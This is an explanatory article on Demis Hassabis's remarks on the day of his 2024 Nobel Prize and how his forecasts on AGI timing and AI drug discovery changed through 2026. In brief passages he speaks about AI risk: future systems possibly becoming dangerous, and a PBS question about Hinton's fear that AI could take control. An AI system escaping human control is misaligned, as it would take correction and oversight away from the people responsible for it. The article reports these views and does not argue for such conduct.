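# Demis Hassabis's remarks on AGI, drug discovery and caution on the day of his 2024 Nobel Prize

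## What Hassabis and Jumper said on 9 October 2024

On 9 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory in London, and to David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington. Hassabis and Jumper had led the development of AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts a protein's shape. They spoke to reporters that day about the prize and what AI might do next. The coverage from that day discussed below does not include two forecasts that commonly appear in summaries of their remarks: that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about a decade away, and that AI would transform drug discovery. Hassabis did say something close to each within the same month.

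Hassabis, then 48, had been a child chess prodigy and designed the video game *Theme Park* in his teens. He later took a doctorate at University College London, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Jumper, then 39, trained as a physicist and worked on computational biology at D.E. Shaw Research before his doctorate at the University of Chicago, according to *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for Chemistry*, Meyer and Kahn's (2024) report in Fortune that morning.

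A protein is a long string of amino acids, generally of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional structure. The structure largely determines what the protein does, so researchers who want to understand a disease or design a drug often need to know it. In 1973 the chemist Christian Anfinsen suggested that the amino acid sequence alone should be enough to work out the structure. For decades no computer method did this well, and researchers could spend months or years in the laboratory determining the structure of a single complex protein.

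Nordic Life Science's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper* describes how DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted protein structures in two stages. A neural network used alignments of many protein sequences to estimate the distances between parts of the folded protein. A separate procedure then gradually adjusted a structure to fit those distances. For most proteins, the result could not match laboratory measurement. For AlphaFold 2, Jumper and Hassabis had the network redesigned from scratch around a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, whose "attention" mechanism learns which parts of the input matter most. The new network produced the positions of the atoms without a second stage. For proteins made of a single chain, it located the backbone to within about one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre.

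DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in 2020. In July 2022 it announced structure predictions for nearly all of the roughly 200 million proteins researchers had identified, and made them free to use in a public database. By the day of the prize, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2.

Baker received half of the prize for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction", according to Reuters' *Duo of computer scientists and biochemist share Nobel chemistry prize* (2024). Each therefore got a quarter of the 11 million Swedish kronor (about $1.1 million).

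Both disputed forecasts concern things Hassabis was already working on, so it would have been natural for him to bring up either subject on the day. DeepMind began in 2010 as "a research lab to build AGI", according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), the slides for his December 2024 Nobel lecture. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that by AGI he means a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. AlphaFold 2 inspired its founding in 2021, according to Isomorphic Labs' *Nobel Prize lecture* (2025).

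### The remarks and where they come from

Most of the quotations come from an online news conference that Hassabis and Jumper gave after the announcement. The same day, Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize's website telephoned both men for their first reactions, Google DeepMind published a written statement from each, and the Associated Press (AP) interviewed them at DeepMind's London offices. Accounts of the day tend to combine these sources, although some lines differ between them and the differences occasionally matter.

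The most repeated phrase of the day was "first proof point". In the fullest account of the news conference, *AI in wrong hands could be 'used for harm', warns Sir Demis* (2024), Nilima Marshall of the PA news agency quoted Hassabis as predicting that people would come to see AlphaFold as "the first proof point" of how much AI could speed up scientific discovery. In his written statement, which appears in Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024), he only hopes that they will. Meyer and Kahn tied the phrase to AI's larger potential to improve billions of lives. Hassabis did talk about billions of lives, both at the news conference and in writing, but in Marshall's account and the DeepMind statement the "proof point" is about the speed of science. That claim is narrower and, on the evidence of AlphaFold 2, much safer. AP's *Nobel Prize in chemistry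 honors 3 scientists who used AI* (2024) reports his practical reason for it, which is that the model finds a structure "within a few seconds or minutes" and saves researchers years of laboratory work.

Jumper talked more about medicine. Meyer and Kahn quoted him at the news conference as saying that the prize stood for the promise of computational biology, and that, through work with AI, "we're ultimately going to make people healthy". Their quotation has an ellipsis in the middle, so the two halves may not have been adjacent. In *AI is changing science* (2024), from the technology site The Next Web, Jumper also said that AlphaFold 2's immediate effect was faster research. He thought that soon "we're going to get better and better at harnessing biology" to make medicines, and he hoped that this would eventually mean a quicker response to pandemics.

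He made much the same point on the telephone to Smith. The episode description in Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024), the Nobel Prize's podcast, quotes him on the "straight line from what we do to people being healthy". In the same call he said that biology needs computation to solve its problems and that he loved that "it's starting to work", a line that Nordic Life Science later reprinted. His written statement is more measured, presenting the award as evidence that AI will speed up science and "ultimately help to understand disease and develop therapeutics". He also used "ultimately" in both of his reported remarks about health at the news conference, and he gave no date for any of these benefits.

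Hassabis, meanwhile, was playing down what AI could do in science. The Academy had given the physics prize to Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield the day before, for work on the neural networks that modern AI is built on, and there was talk of AI taking over the Nobels. Hassabis told the news conference that it was "far too premature to talk about AI being involved in all prizes". His explanation is in Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment*, published the next day:

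> "The human ingenuity comes in first — asking the question, developing the hypothesis"

AI systems, he went on, "can't do any of that", and AI "just sort of analyses data right now".

Hassabis said nearly the same thing in the telephone call. In the transcript, Smith's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), he describes AI systems as tools that are very good at finding patterns and structure in data but cannot work out the right question, "or the right hypothesis, or the right conjecture". He said all of that has to come from the human scientist. He expected the best scientists to do incredible things with such tools, perhaps in smaller teams, because the tools could do much of the legwork.

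The two versions differ in how long he expected the limit to last. At the news conference he said it held "right now". On the telephone he began his answer with "at least for the next foreseeable future", which sounds a good deal longer, though he gave no number of years either time. In both versions he was describing a gap between the AI of 2024 and something he had long wanted. Lazzaro (2024), in *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress towards vision*, published in Fortune the day after the prize, recalled that in 2014 he told MIT Technology Review he dreamed of "AI scientists" that would generate and test new hypotheses about disease. His remark at the news conference was therefore about how far the technology had got, not about what AI could never do.

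Smith also asked whether it mattered that this work had come out of a private company and not a university. Hassabis did not think so. He said that new fields need a lot of expensive computers, and he saw no problem with private funding as long as the research kept to the scientific method. He had modelled DeepMind partly on Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research centre, he said. By the next day, the week's awards had started an argument about Google's dominance of the field, according to Reuters' *Google's Nobel prize winners stir debate over AI research* (2024).

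Marshall's report is again the main source for Hassabis's remarks on the dangers of AI. Hassabis called AI a "very powerful" and "dual-purpose" technology. He thought it could become one of the most beneficial technologies humanity has had, but that "bad actors" could also use it for harm. He said people therefore had to "really think very hard" about how to enable the good uses while limiting the bad ones. TNW quoted a slightly shorter version of the same sentence, without the reference to "bad use cases", which suggests that one of the two outlets edited it, though the meaning is the same.

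He then turned from misuse by bad actors to what the systems themselves might become. Marshall paraphrased him as saying that today's systems were not dangerous, but that this might change as they became more advanced and acquired "human level" intelligence. He wanted research on those risks to start "in a really big way so that we are prepared". Headlines about AI "in the wrong hands" tend to leave out this concern.

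Some accounts of the day also have Hassabis describing himself as a "cautious optimist". The phrase fits what he said, but it does not appear in the reports by Marshall, AP, TNW, or Meyer and Kahn, the Axios story, the written statements or Smith's transcript. The closest self-description with a firm source is from the following day, in Nawaz and Merchant's *Winner of Nobel Prize in chemistry describes how his work could transform lives*. Amna Nawaz of the American broadcaster PBS asked him whether he shared Hinton's fear that AI systems might eventually take control, and he replied that his own view was "sort of more moderate than that". He said that controlling AI systems, understanding what they do and choosing what values to give them were open problems, but that people would solve them "given enough time and effort".

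### The two forecasts

None of the same-day reports by Marshall, AP, TNW, Reuters, or Meyer and Kahn contains the forecast of AGI in about a decade or a forecast by Hassabis that AI would transform drug discovery. (The main Reuters story quotes Baker but neither of the DeepMind laureates.) Both forecasts are also absent from the written statements, the transcript of Smith's call with Hassabis, and the stories that Axios and Lazzaro published the next day. Journalists print only a few lines of a news conference, so a complete recording could still contain one or both. But it seems unlikely that every reporter would have left out a new Nobel laureate's prediction that machines would match the human mind within ten years.

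Hassabis's closest known remark to the subject of AGI that day was the one about "human level" intelligence, which gave no date. The forecast of a decade comes from his talk at The Times Tech Summit, also in October 2024, which Lakshmi Varanasi reported for Business Insider in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis explains what needs to happen*. Hassabis said there that the next step after chatbots would be "agents", systems that can plan, act, reason, remember and use tools, and that an AGI able to reason as well as humans was still a decade away. Varanasi paraphrases the forecast rather than quoting it, and doesn't give the day of the summit, so the talk may have come before or after the prize. The article calls Hassabis "a recently minted Nobel laureate", so a reader could easily have associated the forecast with the prize.

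Hassabis had been giving similar estimates for some time. At a Wall Street Journal conference in May 2023, he said that "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away", as Fortune (2023) reported. This direct quotation is more bullish than the 2024 paraphrase. A decade was then the far end of his range, which puts AGI in 2033 at the latest, whereas Varanasi's account gives a decade as the estimate itself, which points to about 2034. It is hard to say whether he had grown more cautious or whether a "maybe within" was lost in the paraphrase.

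Descriptions of AGI also vary. Hassabis's definition requires every cognitive ability that humans have. Varanasi described AGI as a system that reasons as well as humans, and Meyer and Kahn described it as a single system "as smart as a human". A system could meet one of the looser descriptions years before it met Hassabis's, so the decade is best judged by his own definition.

The drug forecast is better supported by what was said on the day, but mostly by Jumper's remarks. His expectation of getting "better and better" at making medicines is a mild forecast of steady improvement, whereas "transform" suggests that the whole process changes. Hassabis mentioned drug discovery in his written statement, but only as one of the things researchers had already used AlphaFold for.

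The stronger word probably came from the journalists. AP opened its story by saying that the laureates' work could transform how new drugs are made, and Lazzaro used almost the same phrase the next day. Both were describing all three laureates' work in their own words. Baker was the most enthusiastic of the three about drugs, at least in print. He told AP that he saw "fantastic prospects for making better medicines" that act only at the right time and in the right part of the body. A short summary combining these statements could easily turn them into a prediction by Hassabis.

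Hassabis did say something similar soon afterwards. On 10 October he told Nawaz that AlphaFold was "going to be really important for things like drug discovery", and that AI could go on "to try and cure many terrible diseases". The closest match to the popular summary came in an interview that Axios published on 21 October, in which he said that AI can already "revolutionize drug discovery". He was describing what AI could do in October 2024, and did not say when patients would see the results. In the same answer he said "We don't have to wait" for AGI. He was treating drug discovery and AGI as separate forecasts, although the popular summary presents them as parts of one prediction. He thought that the work on drugs could go ahead with existing AI, however long AGI took.

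## The forecast of AGI in about a decade

Hassabis's timeline for AGI is harder to pin down than "about a decade" suggests. Ten years from October 2024 is October 2034. In January 2025, three months after that forecast, he gave much earlier dates, roughly late 2028 to late 2029. He gave later dates than those for most of 2025. In October 2026 he put AGI two to three years away, which again means late 2028 to late 2029, five to six years earlier than his original forecast.

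### What was still missing

Hassabis says his definition of AGI has never changed. In the Indian Institute of Science's *FIRESIDE CHAT*, the transcript of a conversation in Bangalore in February 2026, he said that AGI must be able to do everything humans can, because the brain is the only known general intelligence. Read literally, that includes what Einstein did as well as what a typical person does in a working day. It does not include consciousness. Speaking at Stanford's business school in May 2026, in a transcript published by McDowell (2026), he said that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. He recommended building the first systems purely as tools, which in his view would already be AGI.

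In late 2024 he thought the field was well short of this. That October he told Axios that AI might be "overhyped in the near term" but was "still massively underrated in the long term" (*DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*). In mid-November he told about twenty news organisations in London that large models able to handle text, images and video would be a fundamental part of AGI but would not be enough on their own, and that he expected to need a handful of other major breakthroughs first. Pascual's *Necesitaremos un puñado de grandes avances antes de llegar a una Inteligencia*, in the Spanish newspaper El País, reported these remarks and contrasted them with claims by Sam Altman and Elon Musk that such systems were just around the corner. Hassabis gave no date at that meeting, at least in Pascual's account.

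At The Times Tech Summit, Hassabis named abilities that agents still lacked, such as planning and the use of tools, but a system could have all of them and still not be AGI. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI itself still required reasoning, long-term memory, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and the ability to invent its own scientific hypotheses. He also wanted consistency, because models that were very strong at some tasks were still surprisingly weak at others.

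Much of that list was still unsolved in 2026. In January, Kantrowitz quoted him in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* as saying that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, "has not been cracked yet". In the Y Combinator talk *Demis Hassabis* in April, he described continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and thought AGI would need all of them. Tool use had started to work. He told the Stanford audience that agents were now "genuinely useful" in people's work.

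Hassabis brought his date forward while several of the main items on the list were still unfinished.

### How the date moved

Some of Hassabis's later forecasts are available in his own words, in Kantrowitz's 2025 interview and McDowell's transcript. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) also gives the text of a speech at an AI summit in India, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes an April 2026 podcast.

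Journalists reported the other figures, mostly in paraphrase. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) covers his interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, and the Marketing AI Institute covers his appearance on the Lex Fridman podcast. TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AGI is still 5–10 years away* reports an interview from around the release of Google's Gemini 3 model, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* gives a similar figure from early 2026. The most recent figures come from Ara's *What is artificial general intelligence, and why is Google's AI chief calling* (2026) and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile.

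In the table, quotation marks show where a source quotes him directly.

| When he spoke | What he said about AGI | What that implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | still a decade away | about 2034 | Varanasi |
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| April 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 | DailyAI |
| July 2025 | 50% chance by 2030 | even odds by 2030 | Marketing AI Institute |
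| Late 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 | TelecomLive |
| Early 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 | heise online |
| February 2026 | "maybe within the next five years" | by early 2031 | Digital Watch |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within five years | by 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | "in three or four years" | 2029–2030 | Ara |
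| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 | Kanchwala |

The midpoint of the January 2025 range is January 2029, and that of the October 2026 range is April 2029. Someone comparing Hassabis's forecasts starting from the Kantrowitz interview would therefore conclude that his predicted date had not moved earlier.

Hassabis was probably giving rough answers to differently worded questions, rather than changing his forecast by about five years between October 2024 and January 2025 and then most of the way back by April. Kantrowitz had just asked him whether AGI was "a couple years" away, and "three to five" was a correction upwards. He might well have given a different number to an interviewer who had suggested twenty years.

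The movement during 2026 looks more like a real change in his forecast. The latest date in his range moved from 2036 to 2031, then 2030, then 2029, and he gave reasons. In May he told Axios that he was growing more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and that he could "see agents really happening now" (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. He also described "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, though the systems were not yet improving on their own. At Stanford the same week he said that several things he had expected later had already happened. By October he was saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

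Secondhand accounts have reported some of these steps inaccurately. In Digital Watch's own summary of the February speech, AGI is "likely to appear" within five years, but Hassabis said "maybe". Several October articles give his earlier 2026 forecast as three to five years, which is a fair conversion of what he said at Stanford (the automated transcript prints the year 2030 as "20, 30"). But the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he said "three to five years" at Stanford, with an error of no more than a year. This counts the margin of error twice and would widen the range to 2028–2032.

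### What would count as a miss

If Hassabis in 2024 meant a decade as an upper limit, his forecast will be wrong only if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2034, and arrival in 2029 would make it correct. If he meant it as a median, with even odds of AGI by then, no single outcome could refute it, although arrival in 2029 would suggest that he had been too cautious. If he meant it as a point estimate, arrival in 2029 would make it wrong by about five years.

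Varanasi's wording reads most naturally as a point estimate, but Hassabis's other statements don't fit that reading well. Ten years was the far end of his range in 2023 and again through most of 2025. In April 2026, The Decoder reported, he recalled that his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take twenty years. "I think we're pretty much on track," he said. If he had been working towards 2030 all along, his best guess in 2024 would probably not have been 2034.

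The ranges aren't statistical intervals either. In late 2025 he was saying AGI was five to ten years away, a range that starts around the end of 2030, but a few months earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Together, these statements put about half the probability before the range begins. In the Y Combinator talk he gave his timeline as "like 2030 or something like this", and his other numbers are probably about as imprecise.

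Hassabis most likely meant "a decade" as the far end of a loose range, which makes the 2024 forecast fairly safe. The October 2026 forecast is much riskier because it could be proved wrong by the end of 2029.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

On the day of the prize, Hassabis said that AI could not ask the question or develop the hypothesis, and that it "just sort of analyses data right now". The claim that AI just analyses data is badly out of date as of December 2026.

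In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that as one adds points, the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements have substantially more such pairs than he believed possible, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

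It was one of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. AI's success was not mainly in finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

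Work like this involves forming hypotheses, at least small ones. To overturn a conjecture, a model has to produce a construction that nobody gave it, with some reason why it might work. But Erdős had chosen the problem eighty years earlier, and djbinder's method can only count problems that mathematicians had already written about, usually many times. The count is very strong evidence that AI can solve problems people have posed, but it doesn't show whether AI can pick good problems.

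Hassabis had made this distinction before the results came in. He told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that an AGI should invent conjectures, "not just prove existing ones", and asked whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go. At Stanford he recalled that DeepMind's AlphaGo had found new strategies in a game people had played for over 2,000 years. He said he had been waiting for AI to produce a novel idea of that sort, but that there were higher levels of creativity.

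Something else he said at the London meeting in November 2024 may explain the gap. According to Pascual, he thought AI was well suited to problems that amount to searching a huge number of combinations, provided one can build a model and express the goal as a measurable quantity. A mathematical problem that has already been posed comes close to this ideal, since a proof is either valid or it isn't. Whether a question is worth asking has no comparable measure, and people often can't tell for years.

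In Bangalore, Hassabis called this judgement "taste" and thought it was probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic. He expected that they would have to learn it by doing experiments, as graduate students do. Govindan Rangarajan, the institute's director, doubted that training models on human ratings, the usual method, would help, because it pulls the model towards the average of people's preferences. He suggested apprenticing a model to a single master scientist.

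Half of Hassabis's Nobel-day remark still holds, though the evidence for it is weaker than before. The 2026 results do not show whether a model can come up with an important new question. A model could easily generate thousands of conjectures, but mathematicians might need years to find out whether any of them mattered.

### The general relativity test

Hassabis has proposed testing for this kind of originality by training an AI on human knowledge up to a date shortly before a great discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. In Bangalore, he gave the example of a system "with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911", which would have to come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. (Einstein completed it in 1915, which the transcript misprints as 1950.) Hassabis called this "a true test" of a full AGI and thought it was still a few years away.

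Reports differ on the cutoff. Kanchwala also gives 1911 and general relativity. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), which covers the same Wall Street Journal interview, gives 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers. Hassabis's words in the Bangalore transcript support 1911, though his use of "say" suggests he wasn't attached to the year. He may use both versions.

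They are quite different tests. The 1905 papers include special relativity, which deals with space and time but leaves out gravity. By 1911 Einstein had also proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had used the idea to predict that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A system with a 1911 cutoff would therefore have many of the ingredients of general relativity in its training data, along with strong hints about which problem to work on. But it would lack the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and the equations relating that curvature to matter.

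Much would also depend on the instructions. If the researchers told the system to look for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, they would be giving it the problem, and success would be more like the Erdős result. To test taste, they would have to let the system work out on its own that gravity needed a new theory. Hassabis's reported descriptions don't make clear which instructions it would get.

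The test also has practical difficulties. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data. Later knowledge could leak in through modern editions of old books or through the people who fine-tune the model, which would make a success hard to trust. General relativity is also a single achievement, whereas Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human abilities, so a system could pass and still be bad at long-term planning.

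### Motives and other forecasters

Hassabis runs one of the companies competing to build AGI, which is an obvious reason to discount his forecast of when it will arrive. A near date helps a lab raise money, attract researchers and get a hearing from governments. At Stanford he made a similar complaint about his competitors, saying that some were "way too certain" and that raising money might be one motive for their messaging. He has also admitted choosing some of his own words for effect. After telling Google's developer conference in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", he told Axios that such terms were "a little bit provocative" and partly meant to create urgency.

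Commercial self-interest explains his 2026 forecasts better than the earlier ones. When Google released Gemini 3, he had strong commercial reasons to say that AGI was close, but he said it was five to ten years away. His timeline was also longer than some rivals'. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years, according to a report that Kanchwala cites. Self-interest could also explain the longer timelines, since they might have suited Google while OpenAI was getting most of the attention. But if it can explain both long and short timelines, it doesn't help much in judging either.

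Hassabis has consistently defined AGI strictly, which matters because a lab leader could also claim an earlier arrival by loosening the definition. Kantrowitz in January 2025, heise online in early 2026 and the Bangalore transcript all quote him as requiring every human cognitive ability. "And I mean all," he said in the interview reported by heise online. InternetUA gives a weaker definition, the ability to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level, but this is the outlet's paraphrase.

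Legg uses a lower bar for AGI. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. His forecast is compatible with Hassabis's, though it sounds more aggressive, because Minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and a system meeting Hassabis's definition in 2029.

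The best evidence on how far to trust AI company leaders' forecasts comes from *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. These were short-range predictions about things that are easy to measure, so the pattern may not hold for AGI. If it does, Hassabis's forecast of 2028–2029 is probably a little early, but closer than his original forecast of 2034.

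## The forecast that AI would transform drug discovery

In the year after the prize, Hassabis became more specific about drugs, saying that AI could cut the time it takes to design one from years to months and could eventually cure most diseases. As of December 2026, designing molecules seems to have become much faster, at least by Isomorphic's own account. But the company missed its first target date for testing a drug in people and will probably miss its second, and no regulator has approved an AI-designed drug from any company.

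### The testable versions

In the slides for his December 2024 Nobel lecture, Hassabis used the phrase "years to months" to describe Isomorphic's plan to rethink drug discovery. In a talk in March 2025, he said that a drug takes an average of ten years to develop and asked why AI couldn't reduce that to months, or "maybe even, one day, weeks", according to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*. In September 2025, he told Bloomberg Television that he would like to see drug discovery take months instead of years "in the next couple of years", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025).

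He was less clear about which part of the work would take months. In Cambridge his ten-year figure covered developing a drug, which includes testing it in people. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that it takes ten years "to design just one drug", according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. But ten years is typical for the whole process, and design is only the early part. He probably meant that design would take months, since Isomorphic designs molecules, and that is quite plausible by 2027. The forecast is almost certainly wrong for the whole process, because a single late-stage trial can last for years.

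The forecast about curing disease also varies. *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize* (Albergotti, 2025) reports him saying in January 2025 that AI would "eventually" cure most if not all diseases. Three months later, CBS News paraphrased him as believing that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, or by about 2035. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a prediction from February 2026 that is much easier to meet, that in 10 or 15 years "medicine won't look like it does today". It also reports his belief that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient", a figure nobody can check without knowing whether he meant time, money or something else.

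### How a drug is made

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein they think plays a part in a disease. They then look for a molecule that changes what the target does, often by binding to a pocket in its surface. Traditionally, machines screen a library of 100,000 to a billion compounds against the target. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10<sup>60</sup> small molecules that might in theory make drugs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎"iPhone时刻"*, 2026). Chemists then spend years improving the few promising compounds, balancing properties such as toxicity, solubility and the ability to cross cell membranes.

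The best candidate goes into preclinical tests in cells and animals. If the results are good enough and the regulator agrees, the company starts testing it in people. The table shows typical figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator, collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | several months | about 70% |
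| 2 | up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1–4 years | about 25–30% |

After phase 3 the company applies for approval. Multiplying the last column gives a success rate of only 6–7% for drugs that enter trials, so a company has to start trials of about 15 drugs for each one that gets through. Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

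A predicted protein structure mainly helps chemists find the molecule, by showing where the target's pockets are and what might fit into them. It can also help a little with choosing the target, for instance by showing how a mutation changes a protein's shape. But chemists can't tell from a structure whether blocking the protein would make a patient better, or whether the molecule would damage the liver. Hassabis himself told Albergotti that protein structure and protein design were "only small parts of the whole problem of drug discovery".

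### What AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE add

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape, while AlphaFold 3 can also predict how a small molecule would fit inside it. When Isomorphic Labs introduced IsoDDE in February 2026, it acknowledged that understanding structures had still not been enough to run real drug discovery programmes on a computer. IsoDDE combines better structure prediction with other models.

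IsoDDE's structure predictions improved most where AlphaFold 3 was weakest. Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that outside researchers published in 2025, tests whether a model can place a small molecule correctly in a protein, and sorts the cases by how much they resemble the model's training data. On the least familiar cases, IsoDDE was right about half the time and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on familiar cases. New drug targets are often unfamiliar, so the improvement is useful, but chemists still have a lot to check in the laboratory because the model is wrong about half the time on the hardest cases.

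Isomorphic also reported that IsoDDE could find new pockets from a protein's amino acid sequence alone and could model "cryptic" pockets, which are hidden until a molecule binds. This could let chemists pursue targets they had given up on because they could see nowhere for a drug to attach. For antibodies, which are much larger than ordinary drug molecules, IsoDDE produced highly accurate structures 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 in a test of 334 cases.

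The most useful addition for chemists may be the prediction of binding affinity, which is how tightly a molecule binds to its target. Two molecules can sit in the same pocket in almost the same position, yet one may need a much higher dose to have any effect. Physics-based simulations can estimate affinity well, but they are slow and expensive. Isomorphic says IsoDDE is more accurate than the best of them at a fraction of the time and cost. If so, chemists could rank a very large number of candidates before making any.

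Toxicity and absorption depend on the whole body and are harder to predict. Hassabis has described a platform of many "AlphaFold-level" models that would cover these properties, according to a machine-written interview summary from Summify. Isomorphic's headline results in February, which the company measured itself, covered structure, affinity and pockets, so they give little idea of how well IsoDDE predicts toxicity or absorption.

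By October 2026 the claims about speed had become much stronger. 新智元 reported that, according to a five-year review by Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, IsoDDE can do in days a search of chemical space that would take a traditional drug company years. If that is right, Hassabis's September 2025 forecast has already come true for this step. But design also requires chemists to make and test the molecules, often in more than one round.

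### How much time faster design would save

If design took only three months but everything after it took as long as before, a new drug could still take years to reach a decision, as zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, illustrates. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020, and AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. That would be six to seven years from molecule to decision, even though the drug got through every trial phase and the FDA gave it priority review.

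If developing a drug takes ten years, choosing a target and designing the molecule take three or four of them. Cutting that time to three months would save about three years, and the drug would still take about seven.

The FDA's figures give a wider range. If "several months" means six, the three trial phases take between two and six and a half years, which leaves between three and a half and eight years of a ten-year process. That remainder includes preclinical tests, regulatory review and the gaps between trials, none of which get shorter just because chemists found the molecule sooner. Finding it sooner therefore can't save eight years, and a saving of three seems about right.

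Other companies have already saved a good part of this time with older AI. Hong Kong-based Insilico Medicine took roughly 18 months to go from discovering a target to choosing a candidate for preclinical testing, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Cutting that to three months would save only another 15 months.

This arithmetic is a serious problem for the idea of ending disease by 2035. At zasocitinib's pace, a drug approved in early 2035 would have to exist as a molecule by about 2028. Researchers would have to find the right molecules for most diseases within roughly the next two years, and nearly all of those molecules would have to work. For the forecast to have a realistic chance, trials would also have to become much faster.

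### Isomorphic's record

In January 2025 Hassabis told Albergotti that Isomorphic had over a dozen drug programmes and hoped to have the first of its AI-designed drugs "in clinical trials by the end of the year". That July, Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, told Fortune (2025) that human trials were the next big milestone. No trial had begun by the end of the year. On 20 January 2026 Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

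In May he gave Bloomberg a different explanation for the missed date, saying that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical trials, which Isomorphic had since begun, as Quartz reported. That is possible but not very convincing, because the published quotation says "clinical trials" and Murdoch was still talking about human trials six months later. But Hassabis had only said "we hope". Reuters later reported this as a statement that the company "would" have drugs in trials by then, which makes the miss look worse than it was.

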